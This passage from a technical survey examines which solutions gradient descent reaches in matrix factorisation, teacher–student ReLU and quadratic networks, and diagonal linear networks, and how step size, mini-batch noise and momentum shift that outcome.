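A network with quadratic activations that sums its neurons' outputs computes xᵀUUᵀx, so each training example is a measurement of UUᵀ with A = xxᵀ. These measurements lack the restricted isometry property, but Li, Ma and Zhang prove a similar result for a modified version of gradient descent.

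### Learning one rank at a time

The rival view concentrates on the order in which singular values grow. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, study a product of N full matrices under gradient flow. They assume a balanced start, which means that neighbouring factors satisfy WⱼWⱼᵀ = Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁. Each singular value σ of the product, with singular vectors u and v, then obeys

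dσ/dt = −N σ^(2−2/N) ⟨∇ℓ(W), uvᵀ⟩.

The last factor is the slope of the loss in the direction of that singular value. When the slopes are equal, a singular value of 1 grows 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 with two layers, 464 times as fast with three, and 1,000 times as fast with four. Large singular values therefore outgrow small ones, and adding layers strengthens this effect.

Arora and colleagues tested both views by completing random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. With many observed entries, training at every depth recovered the target, which was also the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. With fewer entries, the norm and rank views led to different predictions, and training ended at matrices with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the smallest-norm fit, especially with three or four factors. Effective rank is a smooth version of rank, defined as e^H,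 where H is the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. If a matrix has k equal non-zero singular values and the rest are zero, its effective rank is k.

Li, Luo and Lyu describe the path as an algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It starts with a single column in U and trains until it reaches a stationary point. If that point is not a global minimum, it adds a tiny new column in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and trains all the columns again. It repeats this until it reaches a global minimum.

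The fully observed problem shows this exactly. With U = √α·I at the start, the eigenvalue that converges to μ follows

σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt)).

For small α, the component with eigenvalue μ stays near zero until about time log(1/α)/(2μ) and then rises quickly. With eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 and α = 10^−6, the rises come at times 2.3, 3.5 and 6.9. The run starts near the origin, passes near the saddle that keeps only eigenvalue 3 and then the one that keeps 3 and 2, and ends at the global minimum. It never approaches the other four families of stationary points.

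When some entries are missing, Li, Luo and Lyu prove that the first phase of gradient flow follows a rank-one path as the starting weights shrink to zero. This requires −∇f(0) to have a unique largest eigenvalue that is positive, and the starting weights not to be perpendicular to its eigenvector. If that path ends at a global minimum, gradient flow ends there too. For later phases, the theorem assumes that each phase ends at a local minimum among matrices of the current rank and that the run approaches it from a suitable direction. In experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 per cent of its entries observed, gradient descent's path approached the greedy algorithm's as the starting weights shrank.

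### A problem on which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem on which low norm and low rank conflict completely. In a 2 × 2 matrix, we observe both off-diagonal entries as 1 and the lower-right entry as 0. The upper-left entry x is missing. Every exact fit has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2, but a larger x brings the matrix closer to rank one:

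| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.099 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0. If the model is a product of two or more matrices and the product's determinant is positive at the start of training, it stays positive, because by the equation for σ above, a positive singular value can't reach zero in finite time. If the model's off-diagonal entries are a and b and its lower-right entry is c, then xc > ab throughout training. As the loss ½[(a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + c²] falls to zero, ab tends to 1 and c tends to 0, so x must grow without limit. At a loss of 0.005, x is at least 8.1, and at 0.00005 it is at least 98.

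Every norm of the matrix grows with x, so training doesn't minimise the nuclear norm or any other. Meanwhile, the effective rank falls towards 1. The strict-saddle theorem doesn't rule this out, because the weights never converge.

The result assumes gradient flow, a balanced start and factors wide enough not to limit the rank. If the starting entries are random, independent and symmetric about zero, the product matrix has a positive determinant with probability one half, and shrinking the start does not change the sign. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two factors whose product starts at a positive multiple of the identity, no larger than the identity. For other depths and starts, they rely on experiments, in which the missing entry grew as the loss fell.

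With two equal factors and a tiny initialisation, the matrix is nearly rank one, and x eventually grows only like (6t)^(1/3) under gradient flow. It takes x about 170 units of time to reach 10 and about 170,000 to reach 100.

This example does not strictly contradict the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, which applies only when the endpoints have a limit. Changing the observed 0 to a small number ε gives a finite version of the problem. With ε = 0.1, the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0.1 and norm 2, while the rank-one fit has x = 10 and norm 10.1. If the determinant is positive, x must be at least 10 at any exact fit.

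The counterexample by Li, Luo and Lyu is essentially this problem with ε = 0.01. The key part of their 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 block with 1 and 100 in the first row, and 100 and a missing entry in the second. Filling the gap with 1 allows the whole matrix to have the smallest possible nuclear norm, 400. Filling it with 10,000 allows the whole matrix to have rank one, but the nuclear norm is then 20,002. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation reaches the rank-one matrix without any condition on a determinant, which refutes the conjecture. Whether 10,000 is the right value depends on the matrix that generated the data.

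### A low-rank fit that training misses

Low rank is not always preferred either. Suppose we observe only the diagonal of a positive semidefinite 2 × 2 matrix, with entries 4 and 1. Putting 2 in both off-diagonal positions gives an exact fit of rank 1. But the gradient with respect to X is a diagonal matrix, so gradient flow rescales each row of U without changing its direction. The rows end with lengths 2 and 1 and the same angle between them as at the start. The final matrix therefore has rank 2, however small α is, unless the rows started parallel, which has probability zero for a random start.

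All exact fits to this problem have trace 5, so they tie for the smallest nuclear norm. The norm view is therefore correct but does not distinguish between them. The greedy theorem does not apply because the first phase ends at a matrix with diagonal entries 4 and 0, which is not a local minimum among rank-one matrices. Arora and colleagues use a similar construction with commuting measurements, in which training minimises the nuclear norm but does not even locally minimise the Schatten quasi-norms. These sum the singular values raised to a power below one and approximate the rank more closely.

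The pattern of observed entries therefore matters as well as their number. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* cites Bai and colleagues (2024), who identify the "connectivity" of the observations as a key factor. It also notes that the greedy picture fails for diagonal networks because, as shown earlier, a coefficient can return to zero.

### Staying near a low-dimensional region

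The more recent *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions* (Ma, Liang and Fattahi, 2025) studies when a training run stays close to a set of simple weight settings, called the implicit region, rather than looking for a quantity that training minimises. For a sparse vector written as β = u∘v, the region contains the settings where u and v are both zero wherever the target is zero. For a target matrix of rank r, it contains every factor U of rank at most r. The region is used only in the analysis, not by the algorithm.

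Their main theorem has three conditions besides smoothness:

- a gradient step from inside the region stays inside it;
- the run starts close to the region;
- a quantity called the deviation rate is at most of order 1/(ηT), where η is the step size and T is the number of steps.

Both examples meet the first condition, because pairs of zero weights stay at zero and multiplying U by a matrix can't raise its rank. But this condition is weak on its own, since the settings supported on the wrong coefficients also form a closed region. The deviation rate measures whether the run drifts away from the region. It is computed by splitting the current weights into the nearest point of the region and a remainder, then taking the curvature of the loss at that point along the remainder. Upward curvature shrinks the remainder and counts as negative, while downward curvature makes it grow and counts as positive,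 with three times the weight.

The theorem also needs small random pushes to get past saddles. Ma and colleagues tested the perturbed gradient descent of Jin and colleagues on a 20 × 20 target of rank 3. It converged when U had three columns but failed when U had four, because each push also moved the weights out of the low-rank region. Ma and colleagues prove that far smaller pushes still escape saddles, and that the number of extra steps grows only like a power of log(1/γ), where γ is the size of the push. In their simulations, γ = 10^−15 was enough, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

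Under these conditions, the method reaches a point near the region of the same kind that Jin and colleagues' algorithm finds, with a gradient of at most ε. It takes about 1/ε² steps, so the allowed deviation rate shrinks like ε². Ma and colleagues call this limit the most restrictive condition and say it may be impossible to prove for some problems. The condition becomes much weaker if the loss inside the region has only strict saddles and well-behaved minima. They prove that matrix sensing has this structure. For sparse vectors and matrix completion, they checked the conditions only in simulations.

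## Which stationary points trained neural networks reach

Networks with nonlinear neurons can have spurious local minima, so the strict-saddle theorem does not determine where their training ends. Most of the evidence comes from teacher–student experiments, in which a student network learns the outputs of a teacher network.

A student network at least as wide as its teacher can always reach zero loss by copying the teacher's weights. If a run stops at a higher loss, the cause is a failure of training rather than the size of the network. Experimenters also know the teacher's weights, so they can compare the two networks neuron by neuron.

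### Sorting the neurons of a trained student

Şimşek and colleagues trained student networks on the outputs of a teacher network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, sampled at 1,681 points on a square grid. They started 50 students of each width from random weights. All the students of width 45 reached an exact fit, but only a fraction of those of width 5 did.

All 50 students of width 10 reached losses below 10^−16. Each of their 500 neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group whose output weights cancel. Of the cancelling neurons, 34 had an output weight of zero, 54 belonged to pairs with equal incoming weights and opposite output weights, and the rest formed larger groups. Deleting these groups and merging the copies would leave the teacher's four neurons, so the students had recovered the target as well as fitted the data. When the teacher had three hidden layers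 of four neurons each, slightly wider students usually failed, while much wider ones succeeded every time.

In these runs, Şimşek and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and then switched to a different algorithm that converges to the nearest minimum. The experiment is good evidence about which minima exist and are easy to reach, but plain gradient descent from the same start might end elsewhere.

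### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

The most detailed results concern a simpler network that adds up ReLU neurons, with every output weight fixed at 1:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

The teacher has the same form, with k perpendicular weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ of length one. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the loss is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over this input distribution. Because the average covers the whole distribution rather than a finite training set, a student with zero loss computes the teacher's function everywhere. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that each student neuron must then be a non-negative multiple of a teacher neuron, and that the multiples for each teacher neuron sum to one.

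The average over inputs has a closed form. If w and v are at an angle θ, the average of ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x) is

‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π).

Even with this formula, nobody knows how to solve for the stationary points by hand. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, let gradient descent find candidates and then certified them by computer. Suppose that at a candidate the gradient has length at most ε, every curvature is at least λ > 0, and the third derivatives are at most B. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

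−εt + ½λt² − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive for some range of t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around the candidate than at the candidate itself, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. A further bound shows that the loss at this minimum is above zero. Safran and Shamir did the checks in arithmetic with guaranteed precision, so rounding errors can't invalidate the proof.

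They used this method to prove that spurious minima exist when the student and teacher have the same width, for every width from 6 to 20 neurons. The result also holds for any larger number of inputs. When there are many inputs, it holds for nearly all randomly chosen teachers, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

Gradient descent often ends at these spurious minima. In 1,000 runs for each network size, it ended at one in 0.3 per cent of runs with six neurons, 34.6 per cent with ten and 94 per cent with twenty. Safran and Shamir found none in networks with fewer than six neurons. The loss curves upward in every direction at each certified minimum, so each has a basin of positive volume.

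These minima are still good fits. With 20 neurons, their average loss was 0.033, compared with about 3.41 for the best constant prediction, so the failed students account for 99 per cent of the variance in the teacher's output.

### Neurons that point the wrong way

With six neurons, three of the 1,000 runs failed, and all three ended at the same point up to the order of the neurons. Five of the student's neurons nearly match teacher neurons. Each has a weight of 0.987 along the direction of the teacher neuron it matches, 0.308 along v₁, the direction of the unmatched teacher neuron, and −0.050 along the others. The sixth neuron should point along v₁, but its weight is −0.60 there and 0.22 along each of the other directions.

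A simple identity helps to explain why this arrangement is stable:

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

The absolute value ignores signs, so if a neuron points along −v₁, the absolute-value half of its contribution is still correct and only the linear half is wrong. The linear halves of all the neurons together depend only on the sum of the weights, so the other neurons can correct the error by turning slightly towards v₁. In the example, the student's weights add up to 0.94 along v₁ and 1.01 along every other direction, close to the teacher's total of 1 in each. Any small turn of the sixth neuron towards its correct direction would raise the loss.

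Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, call such neurons anti-aligned and classify the spurious minima by how many they contain. They also found anti-aligned neurons with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, but not with the S-shaped error function. This agrees with the identity, since the error function changes sign with its input and so has no absolute-value part for a reversed neuron to match. The error-function result comes from only a few runs, in which the neurons' lengths were fixed.

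For Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the dot products among the student's and teacher's weight vectors. With 17 neurons in each network, that leaves 442 numbers to track, however many inputs there are. Huang and colleagues tracked them under gradient flow from 10,000 random starts. The final losses clustered at a few separate levels, one for each number of anti-aligned neurons.

The loss levels can be calculated by assuming that all the anti-aligned neurons in a minimum are alike, and that all the aligned ones are alike. This reduces the conditions for a stationary point to 11 equations, whose solutions closely match the observed losses. The minima that training found fit this assumption, but the calculation doesn't rule out others with a different structure.

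### What one or two spare neurons change

Widening the student can turn a spurious minimum into a saddle. Safran and colleagues widen it by splitting one neuron w into two, tw and (1 − t)w, with t between 0 and 1. As with the smooth activations discussed earlier, the new point is stationary, and the second-order change in the loss determines whether it is a minimum or a saddle.

Safran and colleagues prove that if a spurious minimum has at most k neurons, whose lengths add up to at most k, then splitting at least one of its neurons gives a saddle for every t. In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98. They could not prove that every spurious minimum meets the length condition, so they tested it with at least 500 runs at each width from 6 to 100. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any one of its neurons gave a saddle.

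The theorem concerns points that come from narrower networks. Safran and colleagues acknowledge that a wider network could also have new minima, and Huang and colleagues found some. The table shows where their 10,000 runs ended for a teacher with 17 neurons.

| Anti-aligned neurons at the end | Student width 17 | Width 18 | Width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
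| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Not listed | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

One spare neuron eliminates the minima with a single anti-aligned neuron, and Huang and colleagues also found no stable solution of that kind in their equations. Minima with two or more remain, and the share of runs that end with four anti-aligned neurons rises. A plausible reason is that one spare neuron can take over the function of one anti-aligned neuron but not of several. The 18.79 per cent of runs not listed at width 18 probably either ended at minima with five or six anti-aligned neurons, which the paper illustrates at this size, or had not settled.

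In the surviving minima, the spare neuron is active and its weights are coupled to those of the anti-aligned neurons. These minima are not copies of narrower ones with an idle neuron added. Huang and colleagues tested such copies by slightly perturbing the weights and continuing training. At the original width the student returned to the minimum, but with a spare neuron it moved away, consistent with the splitting theorem.

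### How firm the percentages are

Huang and colleagues write that nearly all runs reach zero loss when the student network has one more neuron than the teacher, but in their own table about two in five do not. They also describe their results as close to those of Safran and Shamir, which is true when the student and teacher have equal widths but not when the student has the extra neuron. The table compares the percentages of runs that ended at spurious minima.

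| Teacher neurons | Equal width, Safran and Shamir | Equal width, Huang and colleagues | One spare, Safran and Shamir | One spare, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6 | 33.27 | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| 14 | 73.6 | 71.69 | 5.5 | 13.50 |
| 17 | 89.7 | 86.79 | 20.9 | 36.88 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 92.54 | 49.1 | 51.46 |

With 17 teacher neurons and one spare neuron, the gap between the two groups' results is far too large to be due to chance. The groups may have classified slow runs differently. Safran and Shamir continued each run until the gradient was below 10^−9 and certified the minima individually. Huang and colleagues followed their runs for a limited number of steps, and 5.62 per cent of their runs at this size ended at neither a local nor a global minimum.

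There is a larger discrepancy between two tables in Huang and colleagues' paper. The second table, which compares optimisation methods, also reports 10,000 runs of gradient descent with 17 teacher neurons. The success rates are 13.25, 64.18 and 77.50 per cent at widths 17, 18 and 19. The last figure is 22 percentage points below the 99.63 per cent in the first table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

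The higher figure is more credible. When Huang and colleagues trained the output weights as well, 99.48 per cent of runs succeeded at width 19, and the final losses they plot for gradient descent at this width are concentrated near zero. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima in 1,000 runs at the same size, where a failure rate of 22.5 per cent would have produced about 225. The 77.50 per cent figure may be a misprint, or it may count unfinished runs as failures. A stricter cut-off for success can't fully explain it, because the second table's figure for width 18 is higher than the first table's.

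In the first table, 36 of the 10,000 runs with two spare neurons ended at a spurious minimum, which implies that a few such minima still remain. At that rate, Safran and Shamir would have expected three or four such runs in their 1,000, so finding none is only weak evidence against the existence of these minima.

### Two neurons

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study student and teacher networks with two neurons each, where the teacher neurons are at any angle up to 90 degrees. They classify every stationary point at which both student neurons are non-zero, and show that each is either an exact fit or a strict saddle. At some of the saddles, both student neurons lie on the line through the average of the two teacher directions. At the others, the student neurons are mirror images of each other and lean out of the plane of the teacher neurons. This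 settles a 2017 conjecture by Tian for these angles. Li and colleagues also prove that gradient flow reaches an exact fit from almost every starting point.

When the initial weights are small, training passes close to one of the saddles. At first the student neurons hardly affect each other, and each turns towards the average of the teacher neurons' directions, which correlates best with the teacher's output. A short weight vector turns quickly, so both student neurons are nearly aligned with this average before they have grown much. They then lengthen until together they fit the data as well as one neuron can. If the teacher neurons are perpendicular, the student neurons' lengths add up to about 1.51 at this saddle, and the loss is 0.089.

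The two neurons then separate. A small difference between them grows at a rate of about 0.60 within the plane of the teacher neurons, and at half that rate in every other direction. Suppose the starting weights are independent normal variables with a small standard deviation σ. For a favourable set of starts, which has a probability that does not shrink as the number of inputs d grows, the time until the neurons have clearly separated is approximately

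0.68 log(1/σ) + ½ log d,

plus a bounded term. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 therefore adds only about 2.3 units of time. In simulations with σ = 10^−4, the separation time grew roughly in proportion to log d, as predicted, while the time from separation to the exact fit hardly changed.

The initial collapse can also happen with more than two neurons. Li and colleagues show that the average direction still correlates best with the output of a larger teacher, provided that the teacher's neurons are all at the same angle to each other and that this angle is at most 90 degrees. The guarantee of success does not extend to all of these larger teachers, because spurious minima appear at six neurons. For three to five neurons, the only evidence comes from Safran and Shamir's experiments, in which every run seemed to reach a global minimum.

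### Extra neurons can slow the final approach

Spare neurons also change the loss around the exact fits. Safran and colleagues prove that with equal widths the loss is strongly convex near each exact fit, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. With even one spare neuron, every neighbourhood of an exact fit without zero-length neurons contains points where the loss curves downwards in some direction. The loss also fails to meet a condition weaker than strong convexity that would still guarantee exponentially fast convergence.

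The smallest case shows the effect on training time. Let the teacher be a single neuron v, and let the student have two neurons, ½v + δu and ½v − δu, where u has length one and is perpendicular to v. For most inputs, both student neurons are active or both are inactive, the δ terms cancel, and the output is exactly right. Errors occur only where |v·x| is less than 2δ|u·x|. This is a thin wedge of inputs with probability of order δ, and the errors there are also of order δ, so the average squared error is of order δ³. For small δ, the loss and the gradient flow are approximately

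L ≈ 4δ³/(3π) and dδ/dt ≈ −(2/π)δ².

The solution has δ ≈ π/(2t), so the loss falls like π²/(6t³). A student with one neuron has a loss proportional to the square of its error, and near the exact fit that loss falls like e^(−t). Reducing the loss by a factor of 1,000 takes the single neuron about 6.9 more units of time, but the pair needs another nine times as long as it has already trained.

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, prove that whenever two or more ReLU neurons learn a single teacher neuron, gradient descent from a random start still reaches zero loss in the limit, but the loss after T steps is of order 1/T³. They prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow, so a better analysis could not recover an exponential rate. The extra neurons only slow convergence in this case, because there are no spurious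 minima for them to remove. With 17 teacher neurons, a wider student is much more likely to approach an exact fit, which for most purposes matters more than the speed of the last stage.

### Quadratic networks

When the activation function is z² instead of ReLU, extra width has little effect on how soon a student network starts to learn. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, study students with p neurons and teachers with p* perpendicular neurons. Each training step uses a new random example, and when the steps are small, training closely follows gradient flow on the loss averaged over all inputs.

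The student first adjusts the lengths of its weight vectors, which lowers the loss without learning anything about the teacher's directions. It then stays on a plateau near a saddle where its neurons are perpendicular to the teacher's. If a typical initial overlap between a student and a teacher neuron is ε, the loss falls during the escape by an average fraction of

4ε²(e^(16t/p*) − 1) / (1 + 2/p* − p/(p + 2)).

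The student's width appears only in the denominator, while the teacher's width sets the rate of growth. For p* = 3 and ε = 0.01, extending this formula until the loss has halved gives a time of 1.35 for a student of width 3 and 1.26 for one of unlimited width, which is less than 7 per cent shorter. Even this small reduction assumes a step size proportional to p, which Bocchi and colleagues found worked best in their simulations. With the same step size at every width, a wider student would escape more slowly.

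On the plateau, the student's neurons grow towards the teacher independently of each other, so adding neurons only improves the chance that one of them starts with a favourable overlap. The Hessian at the saddle is consistent with this. With 1,000 inputs and three teacher neurons, it has about three downward-curving directions for every 1,000 flat ones, whether the student has three neurons or thirty.

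At the end of training, the student has many exact fits to choose from. As with the factor U in matrix factorisation, rotating its neurons among themselves does not change its output. For p = 6 and p* = 3 the exact fits form a 12-dimensional surface. Bocchi and colleagues show that training ends at the point on this surface closest to the start. Let ρ be the table of dot products between student and teacher neurons, divided by the number of inputs. They prove that the matrix

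ρ(ρᵀρ)^(−1/2)

stays constant throughout training, and its starting value determines the nearest exact fit. With one neuron in each network, the rule says that the student ends at w* or −w*, whichever is closer to where it began.

This preference differs from the one for the product parameterisation, where gradient flow generally does not end at the nearest exact fit in weight space. It also matters less, because the quadratic student's exact fits differ in their weights but all compute the teacher's function. For the same reason, training can't identify the individual neurons of a quadratic teacher with p* > 1, even when the student has exactly the right width.

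### From Gaussian inputs to real data

The ReLU and quadratic results assume unlimited noiseless data, Gaussian inputs and a target that the student can represent exactly. Huang and colleagues repeated their simulations with 196, 392 and 784 inputs and random teachers whose neurons were only roughly perpendicular. The levels of the final loss spread out, more so with fewer inputs, but they remained distinct, and the blocks of aligned and anti-aligned neurons were still visible. These simulations still used Gaussian inputs and noiseless data.

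Training on a finite dataset can create spurious minima or eliminate them. Safran and Shamir cite constructions in which a single neuron has many spurious minima on a finite dataset, and proofs that a network has none if it is large enough compared with the data. Bocchi and colleagues leave finite datasets to future work.

Noise would make it harder to tell successful runs from failed ones. With 17 neurons, the students that ended at spurious minima in Safran and Shamir's experiments had an average loss of 0.027, about 0.9 per cent of the loss of the best constant prediction. Noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the teacher's output would add about as much error, so an experimenter who saw only the loss might not notice that the student had missed a teacher neuron.

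Real data also have no teacher of known width. Nobody knows the minimum number of neurons needed to fit a set of photographs exactly, so a finding about "one spare neuron" doesn't translate directly, and the percentages in the tables above are not failure rates for practical networks. The qualitative finding that width makes good fits easier to reach is more likely to carry over, since it appears with both smooth activations and ReLU, and on both Gaussian inputs and a fixed grid.

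Şimşek and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of various widths on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. In narrow networks, the size of the gradient fell and then rose again while the loss was on a plateau, as it would if training approached a saddle and then escaped. The plateaus became shorter as the width increased. In the widest networks, the size of the gradient rose and fell repeatedly, which they interpreted as a series of brief passes near saddles. They did not compute the Hessian at these points, so the evidence for saddles is indirect, and the experiment does not test whether any run ended at a spurious minimum.

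## How step size, noise and the choice of optimiser change the outcome

The earlier formula for the exact fit that the product parameterisation reaches applies to gradient flow on the full training set. In practice, training takes finite steps, usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the examples (a mini-batch), and often adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. In plain linear regression, a run that starts at β = 0 and converges to an exact fit still reaches the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. With β = u∘v, these changes do affect which exact fit the run reaches, and there are formulas that describe the effect.

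### Finite steps shrink the starting scale

As shown earlier, a step of size η multiplies the difference uⱼ² − vⱼ² by 1 − η²gⱼ², where gⱼ is the slope of the original loss along βⱼ. Gradient flow keeps this difference at 2α², which is how the initialisation scale α enters the formula for the endpoint. Finite steps change it, so by the end of training each coefficient has its own effective scale αⱼ,∞, given by

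αⱼ,∞² = α² · |1 − η²gⱼ(0)²| · |1 − η²gⱼ(1)²| · |1 − η²gⱼ(2)²| · …

with one factor for each step. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* proves that if training converges to an exact fit, it is the fit that minimises the hyperbolic entropy with these scales in place of α, apart from a small shift in the starting coefficients. This holds for any step sizes and any mini-batches, with gⱼ computed on the mini-batch used at that step. The paper also proves that training does converge if the steps are below a threshold.

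A smaller scale gives a sparser fit if it shrinks equally for every coefficient, but full-batch gradient descent tends to shrink it unequally. Take the example with input (1, 2) and output 2, where the slopes at β = 0 are −2 and −4. With η = 0.1, the first step multiplies α₁² by 0.96 and α₂² by 0.84. If training starts at α = 0.1, the scales end at 0.088 and 0.057. Had both shrunk to 0.057, β₁ would have ended at 0.040, closer to the sparse fit (0, 1) than the 0.069 of gradient flow. Instead it ends at 0.083, because β₂ has lost more of its starting scale. (Ignoring the shift in the starting coefficients would give 0.092.)

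| Training | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, α = 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.965 |
| Gradient descent, α = 0.1, η = 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.958 |
| Gradient flow, α = 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.996 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.3, if it settles | at least 0.67 | at most 0.67 |

At moderate step sizes, α matters far more than η. The last row differs because of stability. The largest curvature at an exact fit in this example is at least 2|β₁| + 8|β₂|, and, apart from exceptional starts, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η. With η = 0.3 that limit is 6.67, which rules out (0, 1) and every other exact fit with β₁ below 0.67, however small α is.

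Training with steps this large is known as the edge of stability. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* explains it heuristically. The weights of the large coefficients oscillate, while those of the near-zero coefficients hardly move. The oscillations shrink the effective scales of the large coefficients, and these coefficients drift towards zero until the curvature is low enough for training to settle. If the target is sparse, recovering it depends on these large coefficients.

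### Why mini-batches help

Slopes computed from a single example are noisy in every coordinate, including those where the target is zero, so they shrink the scales more evenly than slopes computed from the full data. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables, there are 20 examples, and three of the true coefficients equal 1 while the rest are zero. At β = 0, the expected squared slope on the full data is 1.2 for a nonzero coefficient and 0.15 for a zero one, a ratio of 8. For one random example, the values are 5 and 3, a ratio of about 1.7.

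This explains a simulation in the same paper with 20 examples and 30 coefficients, three of them non-zero. Increasing the step size lowered the test loss of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which used one example per step, but raised that of full-batch gradient descent. The explanation is only partly proved because it assumes that the first few steps largely fix the pattern of shrinkage, which was observed in the paper's runs but not derived.

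Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, had already found a formula for a continuous-time model of SGD. With the loss L scaled as before and hⱼ the average square of input j, it is

αⱼ,∞ = α · exp(−η hⱼ ∫ L dt).

This is linked to the product above because the squared slope on one random example averages roughly 2hⱼL. The integral adds up the loss over all of training, so slower training gives a smaller effective scale. Adding artificial noise to the outputs strengthens the effect, provided the noise fades quickly enough for training to converge.

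The size of the effect follows from the Bregman divergence, which falls at rate 2L under gradient flow. For small α, the integral of L is therefore about ½‖β‖₁ log(1/α), where ‖β‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the final fit. If SGD's loss falls at a similar rate and every hⱼ is 1, then

α∞ ≈ α^(1 + η‖β‖₁/2).

With η‖β‖₁ = 0.4, a start at 10^−5 acts like one at 10^−6. Gradient flow could reach the same fit by starting at 10^−6, but it would take about 20 per cent longer to leave the saddle at the origin.

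Pesme and colleagues checked the formula on a problem with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them non-zero. They ran SGD from α = 0.01, computed α∞ from its loss curve, and then ran full-batch gradient descent from α∞, which reached approximately the same fit as SGD. When both methods started from the same α, with the largest step size at which training converged, SGD found the better solution, and the sparsifying effects of the two methods differed by more than a factor of ten.

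The proof covers much smaller steps. Its explicit condition requires η below about 1.5 × 10^−6 for data of this size with five true coefficients equal to 1, α = 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of failure. A step that small reduces α by only about 0.002 per cent. The direction of the effect is therefore proved for the continuous model, but evidence that the effect is large comes from simulations.

### Momentum

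Gradient descent with momentum updates the weights by

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + μ(θₖ − θₖ₋₁),

with μ between 0 and 1. Papazov, Pesme and Flammarion (2024), in *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks*, show that the continuous version of this method depends on η and μ only through λ = η/(1 − μ)². Settings with the same λ should therefore follow nearly the same path at different speeds. For example, η = 0.01 with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.04 with μ = 0.8 both give λ = 1, but the second runs twice as fast. The known error bounds are too weak to guarantee this match over long runs, though it held in their experiments.

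Momentum also changes the effective scale. When the steps are small and neither uⱼ + vⱼ nor uⱼ − vⱼ changes sign, their exact formula reduces to

αⱼ,∞² ≈ α² · exp(−(1 + μ)λ ∫ gⱼ² dt).

When μ = 0, this is the small-step version of the product above. The paper's approximation uses λ instead of (1 + μ)λ, so it is correct only without momentum. With η = 0.001 and μ = 0.9, (1 + μ)λ is 0.19, so momentum shrinks the scales about as much as plain gradient descent would with a step nearly 200 times larger.

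Since gⱼ here is the slope on the full data, the shrinkage can again be uneven. In the two-coefficient example, a little momentum moves the endpoint away from (0, 1). Papazov and colleagues saw a clear benefit from momentum only when the inputs had a non-zero mean, probably because a shared mean gives every coefficient a large slope. Their data had five true coefficients of about 0.45 and inputs with mean 1. At the start, the square of the average slope is then 7.2 for each true coefficient and 5 for each of the others. With mean-zero inputs, these values would be 0.2 and 0.

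Every effective scale provably shrinks if λ is small enough and the weights stay bounded. In the experimental setting, the proof requires λ below roughly 0.00002, which for μ = 0.9 means a step size below 2 × 10^−7. In the simulations, a much wider range of λ was useful. Test loss fell and then rose as λ increased. At the best λ, some of the differences uⱼ² − vⱼ² had passed through zero during training, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

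### Finite steps with any number of layers

Earlier results for more than two weights per coefficient either treated gradient flow or needed exponentially small steps. In October 2026, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, proved convergence at practical rates for any number D of weights per coefficient. Their first condition on the step size is

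η ≤ 1 / (2D² ‖g‖ b^(1−2/D)),

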